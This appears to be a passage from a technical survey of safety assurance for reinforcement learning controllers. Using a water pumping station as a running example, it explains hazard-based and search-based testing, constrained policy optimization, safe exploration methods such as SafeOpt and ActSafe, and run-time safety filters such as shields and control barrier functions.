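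Hazard analysis instead starts from the harm and works backwards. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts an established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, then ask how each control action could cause those conditions. At the pumping station, the controller might fail to start a pump when the tank is low, run a pump when the tank is full, start one too late, or choose one too small for the demand. Each of these errors suggests a test scenario, such as a hot morning that begins with the tank just above three metres.

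A neural policy has no separate obstacle-avoidance software for analysts to examine, as a conventional drone does, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into phases and tested the whole policy in each. Their simulated drone delivered packages in a forest. They searched over 50 settings, trained the policy for 20 million steps, and then tested how it flew around a tree, with 20 flights at each of several wind speeds. The 95% intervals below are based on the number of flights.

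| Wind speed | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |

The decline in strong wind is too large to be chance, but the rates are very imprecise. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training. Twenty flights with one failure are weak evidence for this conclusion. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even in still air, where every flight was counted as a success, so success in this table does not mean the drone met its safety requirements.

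To fix this, they added stages of training at each wind speed and a penalty for flying too close. The 2026 paper doesn't report the results. An earlier slide presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The slides describe this wind as heavy, but 55% is the paper's figure for medium wind. The slides don't give the number of flights after retraining. If it was again 20, the true rate could be from about 75% to almost 100%.

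The improvement is probably real, and it shows how hazard-based tests can guide training. But once engineers train on a test condition, it is no longer an independent test. They would also need to test gusts separately, because the retrained drone's success in steady wind gives little information about how it handles them.

### Searching for failures

Testers can have a computer search for dangerous situations instead of listing them by hand. Tappler and colleagues describe one such method in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game *Super Mario Bros.* as an example. A search program, separate from the trained policy, tries to complete the task by exploring one sequence of actions at a time. When it reaches an unsafe state, such as Mario's death, it goes back to the last point where it still had other options. Such a point is a *boundary state*, where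 one action can still avoid an unsafe state and another makes it unavoidable.

The testers then replay the successful sequence up to a boundary state and let the trained policy take over. They repeat this from points slightly before and after that state. At the pumping station, the search might find an evening when the tank is at 3.2 metres and only an immediate switch to the largest pump will keep the level up. A policy that rarely lets the tank get that low on its own may never have faced this situation in an ordinary test.

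Chance events make the search slower, because a single try of an action may not reveal its dangerous outcome. If the outcome has probability p, seeing it at least once with confidence c takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) tries. For 90% confidence, an outcome with a 10% chance needs 22 tries, and one with a 0.1% chance needs about 2,300. The search must repeat this for every action in every state it explores.

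STARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, starts from recorded runs of the policy. It combines and alters parts of those runs to create new ones, and uses a machine learning model to predict which new runs are likely to end in failure. On two small control tasks, it found more failures than random testing did with the same effort.

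*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system could fail, because failures that require an extremely unlikely coincidence are of little interest. The search program controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. Lee and colleagues (2015) developed the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and found sequences of events that led to near collisions.

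All of these methods can show that a policy is unsafe in some situation, but a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the policy is safe. Engineers also cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of failures found, because the search is designed to pick difficult situations.

### Estimating rare failures faster

Engineers can use deliberately difficult tests to estimate a failure rate in real service if they know how much more often each condition occurs in the tests. They make dangerous events common in the simulator, then weight each failure by its probability in service divided by its probability in the test.

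Suppose a main bursts during a heatwave on one day in 10,000, the controller fails on 20% of such days, and it never fails otherwise. A random test of 10,000 days would include about one such burst. If engineers instead include such a burst in half of the simulated days, they would see about 100 failures in 1,000 days, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one day in 50,000. Random testing would need more than five million days to reach the same precision.

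In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to traffic. They trained the simulated cars around an automated vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash, then weighted the results to match normal driving. To train those cars efficiently, they removed the long uneventful stretches of driving from the training data. They also ran a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic. They report that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

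The weights are accurate only if the assumed frequency of the dangerous events is accurate. If mains actually burst in heatwaves on one day in 1,000, the true failure rate in the example is ten times higher than the estimate, and simulating more days will not reveal the mistake. The method also does not make a failure easier to find if its cause is something that nobody thought to make more common in the simulation.

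### A worked example: the delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues followed a complete process from requirements to verification for their simulated delivery vehicle. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an assurance method that researchers at the University of York developed for supervised learning. It has six stages: setting the scope, refining the safety requirements, planning the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. After a failure, the developers return to an earlier stage.

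The first step was to set the requirements. The vehicle had 250 units of energy to reach its goal and used one per time step. The limit of 20 time steps in the unsafe zones came from a structured hazard study, which found that a longer stay could seriously endanger the cargo. The 10% limit on collisions was meant to protect the workers who would have to recover a damaged vehicle.

In supervised learning, the data stage produces datasets, but here the simulator generates the data as the vehicle drives, so the teams wrote plans instead. The training plan placed the goal, the obstacle and the unsafe zones at random. It let each practice mission run for up to 500 steps, twice the energy supply, so that the vehicle would explore more. The developers also wrote an internal test plan. The verification team kept its own plan secret, so the developers could not tune the policy to the final test.

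The policy passed the internal test with 602 successes in 1,000 missions, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 63% for its success rate. The vehicle would have needed about 626 successes to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least the required 60%.

The internal results also suggest why some missions failed, which the pass mark does not show. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. Roughly a third of all missions neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, so they must have run out of energy. Because those vehicles had far more time than a typical success needed, they were probably stuck or wandering. The developers could check this by replaying the missions.

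The verification team ran 250 missions in which the vehicle started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The 57.6% success rate in these missions has a 95% interval of about 51% to 64%, so neither the pass on random layouts nor the failure near the obstacle is settled. The 7.6% collision rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because its interval extends to about 11%.

Near the obstacle, the vehicle spent an average of 23.48 steps per mission in unsafe zones, so at least one mission exceeded the limit of 20 and the vehicle broke this requirement. The average of 15.94 steps in the internal test does not show that every mission there stayed within the limit. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in the zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16 even though one mission in five exceeded the limit. The developers should have reported the share of missions that exceeded 20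 steps.

The verification team also used *model checking*, in which a program calculates the probability of an outcome from a simplified model of the system. Their model included only the stage of the mission, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They ran 5,000 more missions to estimate how often the vehicle moved from one state to another. The program calculated a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal, a 5.8% chance of collision and an average of 17.52 steps in the unsafe zones.

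These figures are probably not independent confirmation. If the team set each transition probability to the share observed in the 5,000 missions, the calculated chance of reaching the goal must equal the share of those missions that reached it, so the calculation adds nothing to counting successes. The 95% interval from 5,000 missions is about 59% to 62%, so the sample is too small to show whether the 60% requirement is met. The model is more useful for new questions, such as how likely a collision is from a given distance with little energy left, but its answers may be wrong because it leaves out the vehicle's speed and direction.

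### What a mathematical proof can add

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, which is more than engineers could ever test. The three-number pump controller from the previous section runs the largest pump when 2 × shortfall + demand − 5 is above zero. If the shortfall is at least one metre and demand is at least 400 cubic metres an hour, the lowest possible score is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, so the controller always runs the largest pump.

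A neural network is harder to analyse. In a common design, each unit either outputs zero or is active and passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. If we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a simple formula like the pump controller's. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed how to rule out huge groups of combinations at once. It proved properties of networks of that size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, such as that a network would never advise a turn in certain situations.

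Many neural policies are far larger. Tappler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that verification could not yet handle networks of industrial size, and Senczyszyn and colleagues still described severe scaling problems in 2026. These proofs also usually concern a single decision. To prove that the tank's level never falls below three metres, engineers would have to analyse the network together with a model of the tank and the town's demand, across the 1,440 decisions made each day, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

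## The case for building safety into the learning algorithm

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning want a proof that covers every policy a learning algorithm can produce. Suppose the first policy to run the pumps stays within the safety limits, and the algorithm can replace such a policy only with another that does too. Then every policy that runs the pumps stays within the limits, and the controller could keep learning in operation to adapt to a worn pump or a new housing estate.

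This is a proof by induction, and both premises are hard to satisfy. Someone has to supply a safe first policy, and the algorithm has to determine whether each new policy is safe before running it.

### A limit in place of a penalty

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process. If r is the reward at each step and c is the cost, the separate measure of harm, the task is to

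maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E is the average over chance events, T is the number of steps and d is the limit. At the pumping station, T could be the 1,440 minutes in a day, and c could be 1 for every minute the tank is below three metres and 0 otherwise. With d = 25, the tank may be low for 25 minutes a day on average. (The real station's rule allows no such minutes.) There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and many researchers discount later costs just as they discount later rewards.

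Without a separate limit on harm, designers have to subtract a penalty from the reward and guess how large to make it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the result can depend on that guess. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle, but the safe zone was narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran well but accumulated huge safety costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. With a limit, designers state how much harm they will accept, and the algorithm finds the right weight. They still have to define the cost correctly, because the algorithm will not limit overflows if the cost counts only low water.

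### Limits on average, with high probability and at every step

A limit can apply to the average, to the probability of a violation, or to every single step. Three pump policies show the difference:

| Policy | At most 25 low minutes a day on average | No low water on at least 95% of days | Never below three metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for 20 minutes every day | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Low for 500 minutes on one day in 100 | Met (average 5) | Met | Broken |
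| Never low | Met | Met | Met |

The policy in the middle row averages only a fifth of the limit, but on its bad day the tank is low for more than eight hours, which could leave a town without water for firefighting. A limit on probability doesn't guarantee a low average either. A policy that leaves the tank low for 1,000 minutes on four days in 100 meets the 95% limit, but its average is 40 minutes a day.

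These limits require different mathematics. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) requires h(s) ≤ 0 at every step, where h is positive in any state s that breaks the constraint. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of harm and notes that this limit cannot be rewritten as one on a total or average cost.

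"With high probability" can also describe how certain a guarantee is. Learning algorithms work from noisy data, so most of their guarantees hold only with some probability, such as 95%. A proof might show that, with 95% probability, every policy used during learning keeps the *average* at or below 25 minutes, but that would still allow the 500-minute failure. A proof that the tank *never* falls below three metres, again with 95% probability, is much stronger.

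### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method enforces an average limit by putting a price on the cost and adjusting the price as it learns. The price is called the multiplier, ν:

1. Train the policy for a while to maximise reward − ν × cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Set the new multiplier to ν + α × (cost − d), or to zero if that is negative. Here α is a step size.
4. Repeat with the new multiplier.

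Suppose the step size is 0.05, the limit is 25 minutes of low water a day and the measured low-water time is 40 minutes. The multiplier rises by 0.05 × (40 − 25) = 0.75. If it was 1 before, each minute of low water now reduces the controller's reward by 1.75 points. If the next policy leaves the tank low for 30 minutes a day, the multiplier rises by another 0.25. The multiplier stops changing when the low-water time settles at the limit.

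By the time the multiplier rises, the tank has already been low for 40 minutes a day, which in live use is the violation the limit was meant to prevent. Achiam and colleagues point out that the policy is guaranteed to meet the limit only at convergence. In their test with the four-legged robot, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, about 350 updates in, and then it spiked. Running made violations more rewarding, and the multiplier rose too slowly to compensate. Starting with a very high multiplier is safer, but in simpler tasks an initial value of 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit, could substantially reduce the reward.

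The method assumes almost no prior knowledge, only that someone can measure the cost and set the limit. But it cannot predict a policy's cost, so the only way to find out that a policy is unsafe is to run it. Its guarantee is also of little use to a controller that learns continually under changing conditions, because learning may never converge.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates the cost of a new policy before running it, using data recorded under the current policy. For each recorded situation, it estimates whether the new policy's choice would lead to more or less future cost than the current policy's usual choice, then combines the results into a prediction.

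The prediction assumes that the new policy will encounter the same situations as the old one, but it may not. A policy that lets the tank drain in the evening will face low levels at midnight that are missing from the records. CPO therefore considers only policies in a *trust region* around the current one, meaning those whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most δ. This divergence measures how much the action probabilities differ and is zero for identical policies. Each update picks the policy in this region with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such predictions match the true values and their rates of change at the current policy, so they are most accurate for small steps.

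Achiam and colleagues proved that after such an update the true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. To find ε, imagine letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over again. The largest effect this could have on expected future cost, in any situation, is ε. The bound applies afresh to each update, so the permitted excess does not build up over time.

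However, the permitted excess can be very large. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is up to 0.141 × 0.099 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, even a policy that is always unsafe has a total discounted cost of only 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. To reduce the permitted excess to 5 with the same ε, engineers would have to make δ about 800 times smaller, and the policy would learn very slowly. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that is guaranteed to satisfy the limit, but they judged its steps too small to be practical and designed CPO as an approximation to it.

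The working algorithm approximates further by replacing the reward and cost predictions with linear estimates and calculating everything from a finite sample of experience. An update can therefore produce a policy that breaks the limit. If no policy within reach of the next update is predicted to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost. For extra caution, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

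The tests of CPO used a simulated point robot, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, with policies of two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. CPO held the cost near the limit in all the tasks, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest, which is a clear improvement on the Lagrangian method. However, it still controls only an average, and a pump policy held exactly at the limit would leave the tank low for 25 minutes a day.

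Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) needs no model of the system it controls, but its guarantee assumes that the starting policy already meets the cost limit and that the estimates of reward and cost are accurate.

More recent work tries to make the proof hold for the algorithm that actually runs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a barrier, a term in the objective that pushes the policy away from the limits as it approaches them. It sets the step size so that no update uses more than half the safety margin that the data can support. The proof also covers the slightly altered policies that the algorithm runs to explore. All of them stay within the limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ here is the chance of error in each. With δ = 0.0001, the guarantee is 99% for 100 updates but only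 90% for 1,000. A controller that learns for years would need a very small δ, and therefore more data for each update.

### Expanding a set of known safe settings

An algorithm can keep a list of the options that there is good reason to believe are safe and try only those, instead of limiting how far a policy may move. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced *SafeOpt*, which works this way.

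Suppose operators want to tune one setting, the tank level at which the largest pump starts. For each value of the setting, the safety margin is how far the tank level stays above three metres, in tenths of a metre. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that estimates the margin for untried values, on the assumption that similar values give similar results. For each value, it produces a mean and an uncertainty, which is small near values already tried and grows with distance from them.

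A simple rule is to admit a setting if the mean minus twice the uncertainty is above zero:

- One setting has an estimated margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1. Since 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, the rule admits it.
- Another has an estimated margin of 2 and an uncertainty of 1.5. Since 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1, the rule refuses it.

The refused setting is probably safe. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that its true margin is above zero is about 91%. But an algorithm that accepted a 9% risk at every trial would soon cause a failure. The setting may still be admitted later, because trials of admitted settings nearby will reduce the uncertainty. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.9, the result is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and the rule admits the setting. The safe set grows outwards in this way from the settings it started with.

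Sui and colleagues' rule also uses a known limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin at a tried setting is at least 1.5, and it cannot change by more than 2 per unit of the setting, then every setting within 0.75 units must be safe. In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. In their comparison, a version that only pursued high values sometimes got stuck, because it never tested the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

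They also tested SafeOpt on records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. The task was to find electrode positions that produced a strong muscle response while avoiding positions that produced a weak one, since these can be painful and set back recovery. SafeOpt explored much of the safe set, whereas an unconstrained search soon chose an unsafe position. Berkenkamp (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints, to tune the parameters of a real robot.

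SafeOpt guarantees that, with a chosen probability, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. It will never find a better setting beyond an unsafe gap. The proof assumes at least one known safe setting, a known limit on how fast the true function changes, bounded measurement noise, and a known bound B on the function's complexity.

The proof requires a much larger factor than the convenient two. In the formula of Sui and colleagues, the factor is the square root of 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of trials, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ measures how much the trials could reveal about the function. Even with γ = 1, the factor is more than 200 on the tenth trial at 95% confidence. A setting with an uncertainty of 10 centimetres would then need a margin of over 20 metres, in a tank 10 metres deep.

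Programmers have therefore often used a fixed factor such as 2 or 3, but the proof does not hold for such a factor. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested a factor of 2 on an artificial function that suited the model well, and 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial. Newer formulas give factors small enough to use, but they still require B, and engineers have no obvious way to work out B from what they know about a plant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these methods in practice while they depend on B.

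Two alternatives avoid this assumption. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends on the limit on the rate of change, which has a clearer physical meaning. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses a deliberately high estimate of B from the data and proves safety with that estimate.

### When each action affects the next situation

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but a controller that acts every minute changes the situation it faces a minute later. A tank level of 3.1 metres may be safe now, but that doesn't help if the morning peak will drain the tank whatever the controller does.

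In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to such systems with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. If it is certain to fall at every step within some region, the system cannot leave that region and will settle down. They used a statistical model of the system to find where the function is certain enough to fall, and new data allow the region to grow.

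The 2017 method guarantees safety during learning, but Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that it relies on resetting the system by hand at every time step and on dividing its possible states into a grid. With ten state variables and 100 values for each, the grid would have 10²⁰ cells.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, that a planetary rover on a grid map stays safe at every step. The rover may enter a square only if the evidence shows that the square is safe and that the rover can return from it by a safe route. On real Martian terrain data, the rover never entered an unsafe square, and the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe squares as a method based on Gaussian processes. The algorithm also needs far less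 computation than that method, because updating a Gaussian process takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of observations.

The guarantee depends on knowing exactly where each move leads. This is known for the rover, although which ground is safe is not. A pump controller's operators know that anything below three metres is unsafe, but they cannot predict where an action will lead because they do not know how much water the town will use in the next hour. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, a known limit on how sharply safety changes from one square to the next, and a safe place to start.

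### Scaling up to deep networks

An algorithm cannot keep a list of safe settings for a deep network with thousands of weights. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a model of how the system responds to actions and uses it to judge whole policies. Many versions of the model usually fit the data, so ActSafe accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is within the limit under the worst of them. It first runs the accepted policies that lead to situations where the model's predictions are least certain. As data accumulate, fewer versions fit and ActSafe can accept more policies. It then switches to maximising the reward.

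A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes at least one policy already known to be safe, because "without any prior knowledge about the system, ensuring safety is unrealistic". It also assumes smoothly varying dynamics, random noise of a known form and a bound on complexity similar to SafeOpt's.

Using Gaussian processes, ActSafe did nothing that counted as unsafe in ten episodes of exploration on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data. The algorithm treats an outcome as uncertain where the networks disagree. This version first collects data for 200,000 steps without being penalised for unsafe behaviour.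 Those steps make up less than 5% of all the data, and As and colleagues compare them to a supervised trial period. Afterwards, this version broke the safety limits much less often than earlier methods did, but the proof does not cover it.

The gap exists partly because nobody can search every version of a complicated model for the worst one. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of versions at random and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit under all of them. If at least one version is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe on it.

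Vignola and colleagues prove how many versions are enough. For a failure probability of δ, the number is ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of state variables and k depends on how complicated the system is and how close a match is required. With k = 5 and δ = 0.05, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 versions, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion. They describe this as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer were enough in their experiments. For large systems they too use an ensemble of neural networks, so the formal guarantee does not cover the form of the method that engineers would deploy.

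### Starting from a cautious policy

All these proofs require a safe starting point. In recent work, this is often a cautious policy trained in a simulator or by offline reinforcement learning from recorded data. The system then improves this policy in live use.

Wendl and colleagues call their version SOOPER. Before each action, it adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the system may take the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

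Suppose the limit is 25 minutes of low water, and the tank has already been low for 12. The learning policy proposes to leave the pumps off. If the pessimistic estimate of further low-water time is 10 minutes, the total is 22 and SOOPER allows the action. If the estimate is 15 minutes, the total is 27 and the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

The switch resembles a safety filter, but SOOPER also builds it into the training. SOOPER trains the learning policy in a model of the system and ends an episode whenever the switch would have been triggered. The learning policy then receives only the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch whenever it can safely earn more reward by doing so.

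The method guarantees that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the cautious policy meets the limit under every version of the model that is plausible at the start. It also assumes that the real system is one of those versions and that engineers know how sharply its behaviour can change. If they trained the cautious policy in a simulator, they also need to know how wrong the simulator could be.

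*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) applies a related design to robot arms. A separate recovery policy takes control when the predicted risk over the next few steps is too high, while the main policy continues to learn.

Two teams have tried their methods on a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind tyres:

| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
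|---|---|---|
| Source of the cautious policy | A physics simulator | Recordings of the real car |
| Learning runs on the car | 5 | 3 |
| Reward after learning | About twice the cautious policy's | Higher than the cautious policy's |
| Reported safety cost | Within the limit throughout | Within the limit throughout |

Wendl and colleagues also started from two million recorded steps of a simulated robot, and again the system improved while staying within the limit. The race car results are more impressive because delays in the controls and tracking cameras make the car hard to predict, but they come from very few runs. Even if none of five runs breaks the limit, the true share of runs that would break it could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. In their experiment, Vignola and colleagues defined the cost as the energy lost in collisions, so a light touch counted less than a hard crash.

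Both teams name the same unsolved problems. Their safety limits apply to the average cost of an episode, so they do not rule out a rare disaster. Their methods also learn in separate episodes, and somebody puts the car back at the start after each one. Nobody can reset a town's water supply like that. If the controller performs badly one day, the tank may start the next day emptier than any starting level the proof allowed for.

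## The case for checking every action of a system that learns

Control engineers often have to rely on a controller that nobody can verify, such as a human pilot, so they put a safety filter between the controller and the machine. The filter is small and fixed, so engineers can verify it once and let the policy behind it keep learning in operation.

### The parts of a safety filter

At the pumping station, the arrangement would have four parts:

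- The *learner* proposes an action every minute, such as leaving the pumps off.
- The *monitor* predicts whether that action could let the tank fall below three metres.
- The *backup controller* is a simple rule that keeps the tank safe, such as running the largest pump.
- The *switching rule* determines which action reaches the pumps, and when the learner regains control.

Engineers call this *run-time assurance*, because the check happens while the system runs. They must verify every part except the learner. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that this verification gets no harder as the learner becomes more complex.

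The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. They wanted to let engineers upgrade control software while it was in use. A simple, well-tested controller stood by to take over if the new one misbehaved.

A filter of this kind now protects fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take during this one recovery manoeuvre, and takes over when that path would come too close to the terrain. The check doesn't depend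 on why the aircraft is diving, and it would work the same way if a neural network were flying.

### When a filter must intervene

A filter has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 12 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every half second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 10 metres at this speed. The filter adds up how far the car would travel if it took the proposed action for half a second and then braked fully:

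| Proposed action | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10 m | Allowed |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 12.3 m | Blocked |
| Hold speed | 5 m + 10 m = 15 m | Blocked |

The *safe set* contains every situation from which the car can still stop in time. If the car starts in this set and the filter allows only actions that keep it there, the car never hits the obstacle. The proof is by induction, like those for safe learning algorithms, but it runs from one action to the next and assumes nothing about the policy. For most machines, the hard part is working out the safe set, which engineers do in three main ways.

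### Shields computed from a model

A shield is a filter computed in advance from a model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

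The computer treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. It starts by marking the unsafe states as lost. It then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a lost state under some flow that the model permits, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it cannot lead to a lost state. In this example, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve can close again. Within the model, the shield never blocks an action that is certain to be safe.

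At a real waterworks, a main could burst at any time, so no action is certain to be safe and a shield of this kind would block them all. A probabilistic shield instead calculates p(s, a), the highest achievable probability of staying safe over the next k steps after taking action a in situation s. Könighofer (2023), in *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, gives two rules for using it:

- With a fixed threshold γ, block the action if p(s, a) < γ.
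- With a relative threshold λ, block the action if p(s, a) < λ × p(s, a\*), where a\* is the safest action available.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.95:

| | Largest pump | Smallest pump | Pumps off | Fixed rule allows | Relative rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Both pumps | Both pumps |
| After a burst main | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Nothing | Both pumps |

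The fixed rule can leave the controller with no permitted action when it most needs one. The relative rule always permits the safest action, but after the burst it also permits one with a 22% chance of harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two rules. Its shield applies a fixed threshold when at least one action meets it, and otherwise allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest.

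*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead applies a relative threshold to the risk of harm. For example, the shield might allow up to twice the lowest available risk. On the ordinary evening, the limit would be 2%, so the shield would block the smallest pump because its risk is 4%. After the burst, the limit would be 40%, and the shield would allow that pump.

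They tested the method on the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player must collect dots without being caught by ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learner won no games with or without the shield. The shield checked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

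Even with a longer horizon, these rules would let small risks add up. The probability p(s, a) is calculated as if the controller makes the safest choices from then on, but the learner may keep choosing actions that are only just acceptable. If the action taken each minute carries a 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of harm over a day is 76%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the overall probability of harm and be as permissive as possible. One reason is that whether an action is acceptable depends on the risks already taken. A 3% risk in the evening fits within a 5% daily limit after a cautious morning, but not if the controller took a 4% risk at breakfast.

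### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking whenever an action fails the check is safe, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching back and forth can wear out equipment and make the ride unpleasant. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a formula h that measures the safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe set. For the car, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, so h = 12 − 10 = 2 metres.

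The filter limits how fast the margin can shrink. One version of the rule is

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the car may use up at most half of its remaining margin in each half second, so h never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to the learner's proposal. If the learner proposes holding speed, the filter brakes at about 3.9 m/s², whereas a Simplex switch would brake at the full 5. A smaller η makes the filter intervene earlier.

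The rule is useful only if some available action always satisfies it. At the pumping station, setting h = tank level − 3 metres can fail this requirement, because if the town uses water faster than the largest pump can supply it, the level falls whatever the filter does. Engineers would have to account for future demand in h. For complicated machines, they often cannot find a good formula, or they find one whose safe set is much smaller than the true one.

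### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a safe plan at every step instead of using a formula for the safe set. Let u be the learner's proposed action and v₀, v₁, …, v_{N−1} a plan for the next N steps. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − v₀‖² subject to: every predicted state is within the limits, and the last is in the terminal set

The *terminal set* is a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If a safe plan can begin with the learner's action, the filter lets that action through. Otherwise, it uses the closest action that can begin a safe plan. If it finds no safe plan, it continues with the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set.

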